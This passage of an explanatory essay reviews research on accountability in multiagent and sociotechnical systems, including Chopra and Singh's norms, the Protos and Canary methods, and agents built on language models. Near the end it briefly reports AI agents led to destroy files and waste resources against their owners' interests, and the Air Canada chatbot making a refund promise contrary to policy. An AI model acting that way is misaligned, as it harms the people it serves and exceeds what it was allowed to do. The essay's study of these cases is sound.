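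The proof does not cover conflicting needs. If the car owner also wants to keep her personal data private, the parties can record the conflict, but they can satisfy only one need and the design process fails. Chopra and colleagues leave negotiation between stakeholders out of scope. This limits what Protos could do for the hospital, where Emergency and the inpatient departments have conflicting priorities. Protos also produces only commitments, so it could not derive the power to decline excess work.

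Chopra and colleagues evaluated Protos in a single session with eight doctoral students in computing, all familiar with goal modelling. Each student played a stakeholder in the London Ambulance System, a standard case in software engineering, and together they designed a set of commitments. In one, the call taker commits to the caller to record an incident once the caller has given an address and status. The students also worked out details of the interaction that were missing from the description they started with.

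Chopra and colleagues report that the list of unmet needs helped the students track their progress and know when to stop. They compared the result with a published i* diagram of the same system. No second group used i* or any other method, so the session shows that trained students can use Protos, but not whether it works better than the alternatives. They acknowledge that the students were cooperative and that real stakeholders might be more aggressive, possibly enough to make the design process fail.

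### Canary

Protos assumes stakeholders already know what they need. In *Canary*, Kanchev, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2017) look for needs in online discussions about software. They pay people to label comments as requirements, solutions, expressions of support or rebuttals. An analyst can then search the labelled comments for, say, the most popular or most controversial requirements. The search takes account of votes and replies, counting support in a comment's favour and rebuttals against it.

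In Canary, a requirement is something a user wants from an application, such as a button in Google Maps that finds a petrol station along the route. Canary does not identify who should be accountable for providing it, or whether the user has a legitimate claim to it. If a nurse complained online that she never heard about transfer orders, Canary could record her complaint and her colleagues' support for it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the IT operator should be accountable for the notifications, and to whom.

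Kanchev and colleagues tested whether untrained people could do the labelling. They took five discussions about Google Maps, four from Reddit and one from a Google forum, with 883 comments in all. They divided these into 38 portions and had two people label each one. The 44 workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and earned four dollars per task, which took about 35 minutes on average.

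Kanchev and Murukannaiah labelled the same discussions themselves as a standard of comparison. On average, 94% of the passages that the workers labelled as requirements matched the experts' labels (a precision of 0.94), and the workers found 71% of the requirements that the experts had found (a recall of 0.71). The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.81 for requirements and between 0.67 and 0.70 for the other three labels.

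These results suggest that untrained workers rarely mistake other comments for requirements, but miss more than a quarter of the real ones. Kanchev and colleagues note that the two experts had helped design the evaluation, which might have influenced their labels. They also note that results might differ for discussions of other applications or on other sites.

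## Who answers for autonomous agents

In the hospital, the IT operator answers for the medical record software. Chopra and Singh apply the same rule to all software, however autonomous. In 2021 they wrote that a principal is accountable for whatever the software "seems to do". A bank that lets a program decide on loans therefore answers for those decisions as it would if a clerk had made them.

The rule follows almost directly from Chopra and Singh's definitions, since only people and organisations can be principals. It is also practical, because a customer can sue a company and recover money from it, which she can't do with a program. But the rule doesn't determine which principal is accountable. A driverless car, for example, has a manufacturer, an owner and a garage that installs its updates. In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) say it would be unsatisfactory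 if the car's autonomy excused the manufacturer from answering for accidents. The owner and the garage might also have to answer, depending on what each has committed to.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that the owner isn't the only responsible party. A driverless car receives no direct instructions, so they think any agent with a degree of autonomy should take a degree of responsibility. They consider an agent accountable if it could have done its task but didn't. They would hold a delivery vehicle accountable for missing a deadline it could have met, whereas Chopra and Singh would hold the delivery firm accountable. The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems, because Yazdanpanah and colleagues also say that delegating a task doesn't necessarily transfer all the accountability for it. The firm may still have to answer for giving the job to an unsuitable vehicle.

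### Dilemmas and driving lessons

The 2018 paper is mainly about what it means for a whole sociotechnical system to be ethical. Researchers more often ask how a single agent can make ethical decisions, which Chopra and Singh call "ethics in the small". Such research often starts with the trolley problem, in which someone must either let five people die or save them by killing one. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had suggested that studies of people's moral views could inform how self-driving cars decide.

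Chopra and Singh think this research is unproductive, and they call surveys about dilemmas "little more than parlor games". Philosophers have argued for centuries without settling on one set of principles, and the principles they have found useful conflict with one another. Even an agreed principle would be hard to program. Their example is the rule that an agent may do anything that does not harm humans, which Chopra and Singh attribute to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. To follow it, the agent would need a definition of harm and would have to work out all the consequences of its actions.

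Chopra and Singh propose to treat the norms of a sociotechnical system as its ethics for all practical purposes. They point out that driving schools teach people to keep their hands on the wheel and stay off the phone, not to resolve grand dilemmas. In their view, if the norms leave someone with no acceptable choice, the system is at fault. When Jean Valjean steals bread to feed his sister's family in *Les Misérables*, they blame the society that put him in that position and decline to judge him.

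This directs attention to norms, which people can change, but Valjean still has to decide whether to take the bread. A car in an emergency also has to act before anyone can revise the norms, so its designers need a rule for when norms conflict. Chopra and Singh don't offer one. They may also dismiss the surveys too quickly, since they want norms to reflect what stakeholders value, and asking people is one way to find that out.

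### What makes a system ethical

Chopra and Singh define a system as ethical at a given time, relative to a given set of values, if and only if its outcomes align with those values at that time. They use "outcomes" to mean the state of the system, as recorded in the events that have occurred.

A system can therefore be unethical even if everyone obeys its norms. In Chopra and Singh's driverless car example, the owner authorises the manufacturer to record operational information, and the manufacturer may not share it with third parties without consent. The manufacturer could still listen to passengers' conversations and use them to target advertisements. That would break none of the specified norms but would conflict with the value of privacy.

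The definition is also relative, since two systems may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. A healthcare system that leaves people with preexisting conditions uninsured might be ethical by its own values but not by a critic's, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either set. It also doesn't specify how closely outcomes must align with values, or whose values count when stakeholders within one system disagree, as the hospital departments did.

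Stakeholders keep norms and values aligned through governance, which Chopra and Singh divide into design, enactment and adaptation. In design, the stakeholders choose norms and check that these meet everyone's requirements and that no stakeholder has been left out. For example, a car's owner may not drive it without a roadworthiness certificate, and the manufacturer commits to the regulator to install a device that disables the car after an hour of uncertified driving. The owner has the power to override the device by declaring an emergency.

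Enactment concerns whether the principals did what the norms required, for example whether the owner took the car for inspection and the garage installed the updates. In adaptation, the stakeholders use what they have learned to revise the norms. If one model of car handles an unforeseen situation better than the rest, they might write the relevant part of its control algorithm into the safety standards.

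### The mortgage lender

Chopra and Singh's main example of governance comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A finance company uses an algorithm to decide mortgage applications. The algorithm doesn't use race as a criterion, but it increasingly approves white applicants and rejects black ones. A rejected applicant sues, and an investigation finds that the algorithm is turning down worthy black applicants. Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the case to argue for transparent and predictable algorithms, since it may be impossible to find out why an advanced AI system behaves as it does.

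Chopra and Singh describe how a regulator could call the lender to account and find that it used no ethnic criterion, broke no fair-lending norm, did not foresee the result and was not negligent. The regulator would therefore clear the lender of wrongdoing. In Chopra and Singh's terms, the lender is accountable because the norms apply to it, but it is not to blame.

The regulator can then change the norms to close the loophole, and the lender must alter its algorithm or risk violating them. The regulator can also require lenders to monitor their outcomes and report every quarter. This would help with observability, since an applicant sees only her own rejection and the pattern appears only across many applications.

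Chopra and Singh say that the outcomes "fly in the face of" non-discrimination norms that are already law, yet the regulator in their story finds no violation. Presumably the law restricts the criteria a lender may use but not the outcomes. If it also covered outcomes, the lender would have violated it without knowing.

This is a poor outcome for the people the algorithm wrongly rejected. The new norms protect later applicants, but those already rejected still have no mortgage. The lawsuit drops out of the story, and the lender explains itself only to the regulator. That explanation covers the lender's own conduct, so an applicant might learn that nobody intended to discriminate but not why she was turned down.

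Chopra and Singh's own definition gives a reason to do more than change the norms. If outcomes include everything that has happened so far, the wrongful rejections remain outcomes after the norms change and still conflict with the value of fair lending. Their model could also express a remedy, such as a commitment by the lender to each applicant to reconsider her case if the regulator finds that its method rejects worthy people. The lender would owe her this whether or not it was to blame. In 2021 they said only that a leak of medical records would "possibly" call for a remedy, which leaves the parties to specify when one is due.

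Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, separate remedies from fault more explicitly, writing that a remedy may be necessary even when the party giving the account is not liable. Following a paper on children's rights by Elizabeth Gibbons, they list four kinds of remedy: correcting the error, sanctions, compensation, and measures to prevent it from happening again. The regulator's new norms are preventive measures, while the rejected applicants would want correction or compensation.

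### Can an agent be accountable?

The wording of the 2018 paper is hard to reconcile with the rule that software is never accountable. Chopra and Singh define an agent there as a machine, which may include hardware as well as software. They write that an autonomous agent has no meaningful autonomy unless norms and accountability connect it to other agents, and that "to be autonomous is to be accountable". Taken literally, this makes some machines accountable. In the 2014 manuscript, they had said that only autonomous principals could give or take an account.

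Chopra and Singh probably hadn't changed their minds. The 2018 paper also says that agents represent principals, and in its mortgage example the regulator calls the lender to account, not the algorithm. In 2021 they again defined the parties to an accountability requirement as principals, although they also mentioned an agent that might violate a requirement "that it is accountable for". They most likely used "agent" loosely to mean a program together with whoever it acts for, but someone who read only the 2018 paper could reasonably conclude that they think machines can be accountable.

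The difference matters for liability because, if the lender could name its algorithm as the accountable party, the applicant would have nobody to recover damages from.

### Agents built on language models

Chopra has since applied his approach to agentic AI, in which agents use large language models to act for their users. His abstract appears in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, a report by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. He thinks language models could reduce the work of building agents. An agent could talk to its user, work out the relevant constraints and act on them, without a programmer specifying everything.

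Chopra objects that current frameworks for autonomous agents miss the context and meaning of what the agents do. For instance, when an agent accepts an offer, it sends a message and changes what its principal owes. He recommends combining research on norms, which represents such changes, with the reasoning of language models.

In 2026, Chopra contrasted agentic AI with his own approach in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, on one slide for a panel at EMAS, a workshop on engineering multiagent systems. He describes agentic AI as conceptually a single agent, with orchestration, natural language and "soft guardrails". His approach has many agents of different kinds, formal specifications of their interactions, and "hard guardrails".

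The slide doesn't explain these terms. Presumably, a soft guardrail is an instruction that a language model may fail to follow, and a hard guardrail is a check in ordinary code, like the one in Kiko that stops contradictory messages. If hard guardrails also blocked every violation of a norm, they would produce what Chopra and Singh call tyranny. To be consistent with his earlier work, hard guardrails should apply to the form of the interaction and leave principals free to break a commitment, though they must then answer for it.

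Neither the abstract nor the slide discusses who is accountable when a language model gets something wrong. A ten-member Dagstuhl working group that included Chopra and Singh came closer to the question by proposing "social agentic systems", whose agents can represent norms and communicate about them. In the group's example, two researchers plan to share a taxi to a seminar, but one learns that her train is late. Her university requires her to take the train for trips under 700 kilometres, so her agent has to consider whether to break that rule by booking a flight, and what to tell the taxi company.

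The group also mentions the Air Canada case, where the airline's chatbot told a customer he could apply for a refund, contrary to company policy. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable in 2024, which is consistent with Chopra and Singh's rule. The group asks whether a language model can recognise that it is making a commitment. It suggests keeping commitments in a database, so that the model can decide whether to make or break them. A separate component might check the model's output for social appropriateness, or add to its prompts beforehand.

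The group reports no working system for these proposals and doesn't discuss how much of the decision an airline should leave to the model. If the airline must answer for a broken promise, it has good reason to limit what the chatbot can promise and to have an employee decide which promises to break.

### Agents that give accounts

Chopra and Singh's work on accountability has drawn little published criticism. The most sustained comes from researchers who want software agents themselves to take part in accountability. In *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (2018), Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos doubted whether Chopra and Singh had added much to existing techniques for reasoning about norms and commitments. They said it was unclear whether Chopra and Singh thought accountability needed anything different.

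Cranefield and colleagues proposed that an accountable agent should know what others expect of it and keep enough information about its past reasoning to answer questions. It should also be able to argue about its plans and norms, and to change how it reasons as a result. If its actions affect people, it should take human values into account.

In 2021, Chopra and Singh agreed that these capabilities are useful for building agents that respond to accountability requirements, but they did not say that an agent with all of them would be accountable. As a further direction, they suggested that stakeholders negotiate the norms and remove those that people often need to violate for good reason. They did not address what their model required beyond existing techniques.

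Cranefield and Oren returned to the subject in April 2026. They consider norms and commitments important but not enough, because accountability also involves a process. The party called to account first provides information, both sides debate it, and the party that asked for the account then reaches a judgment and may choose a remedy. An agent would need to decide what to record, how much to disclose and when it is worth demanding an account from someone else.

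They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map and arrives hours late, while the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that a norm allows this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and has the drones postpone maintenance so they can survey more often. Several drones later stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator should have consulted a technician.

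The robot's answer leads to a better norm, much as the regulator's inquiry does in the mortgage example. Cranefield and Oren add the conversation that leads to the better norm, whereas Chopra and Singh leave that conversation almost entirely to the principals. Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda and have not built such an agent.

In their criticism, they cite only two of Chopra and Singh's joint papers, one from 2016 and the single-page workshop publication from 2014. They cite neither the 2018 paper nor the 2021 article, in which Chopra and Singh had replied to Cranefield's earlier proposal. Much of the criticism still applies to the 2021 model, which gives the account-taker standing to demand an explanation but doesn't specify what a good explanation contains or how to judge one. An engineer could add a commitment to explain any violation within, say, three days, but the parties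 would still need a way to decide whether the explanation was adequate.

The two sides also address different questions. Cranefield and Oren set aside the accountability of the organisations that develop and deploy AI, and ask how agents could hold one another to account. The supply robot could give its account to the operator while the country that sent it remained answerable to the wounded. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder on tasks for which it might face a sanction. A sanction might improve the robot's behaviour, but it would not compensate anybody.

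### Modelling the account itself

Matteo Baldoni and colleagues at the University of Turin have gone further towards a working version. Chopra and Singh represent what a party is accountable for, and Baldoni's group also represents the account the party gives. Cranefield and Oren describe each accountability agreement in the Turin work as recording who gives the account, who receives it, when the receiver may ask for it, what form it may take and which task it concerns. The account is a sequence of events, and an agent in charge of a large task can assemble its account from those of the agents that did the parts.

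The main purpose is to keep a system working when something goes wrong. De Vos and colleagues report that Baldoni and his colleague Cristina Baroglio, speaking at Dagstuhl, described accountability as a way to establish feedback chains among agents. In the hospital, an agent that couldn't obtain a bed would report this to an agent that could try another ward. Baldoni's group has implemented the approach in JaCaMo, a platform for programming multiagent systems.

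Cranefield and Oren consider this a well-founded way to handle the first stage, in which an agent provides information. They object that it assumes that agents are fairly similar and share a view of the task, and that a single list of events is enough. A patient who waited for hours would probably want reasons as well as events, and might dispute them. The approach could still be a useful addition to Chopra and Singh's model, because it gets the facts to someone who can act on them in time. Baldoni has also worked with Chopra on Azorus, which tracks commitments but doesn't represent accounts.

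### Harm that no single principal controls

The rule that every agent has a principal who answers for it is hardest to apply when many agents cause harm together, because responsibility is hard to attribute when agents trigger one another's behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes case studies in which people led AI agents to act against their owners' interests, for example by destroying files or using up resources in endless loops. People tended to treat the owner as responsible, but the agents did not reliably act as if accountable to the owner.

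In the 2014 manuscript, Chopra and Singh mentioned a similar problem, the Flash Crash of 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They wrote that investigators found no firm in breach of the rules and pointed to a complex pattern of trading. Prosecutors have since won a guilty plea from one trader, Navinder Sarao, whose manipulation they said contributed to the crash. But such a crash could happen without any violation, leaving no firm with a breach to explain.

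Chopra and Singh suggest a partial answer in their 2018 paper, where they say that some principal should be accountable for questionable outcomes even when everyone has complied with the norms. A stock exchange, for example, could commit to the regulator to halt trading whenever prices fall too fast. It would then have to answer for a crash, whichever firms' programs had caused it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues mention a different approach, dividing responsibility among the members of a group according to what each contributed, but note that existing methods require too much computation.

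Making the exchange accountable works because the firms have all joined it and accepted its rules. Agents that meet on the open internet may not share an organisation that could take on such a commitment. *Agents of Chaos* also notes that today's agents lack verifiable identities and reliable authentication. Even if a principal is accountable for what an unidentified agent did, the person harmed can't demand an explanation until she finds out whose agent it was.
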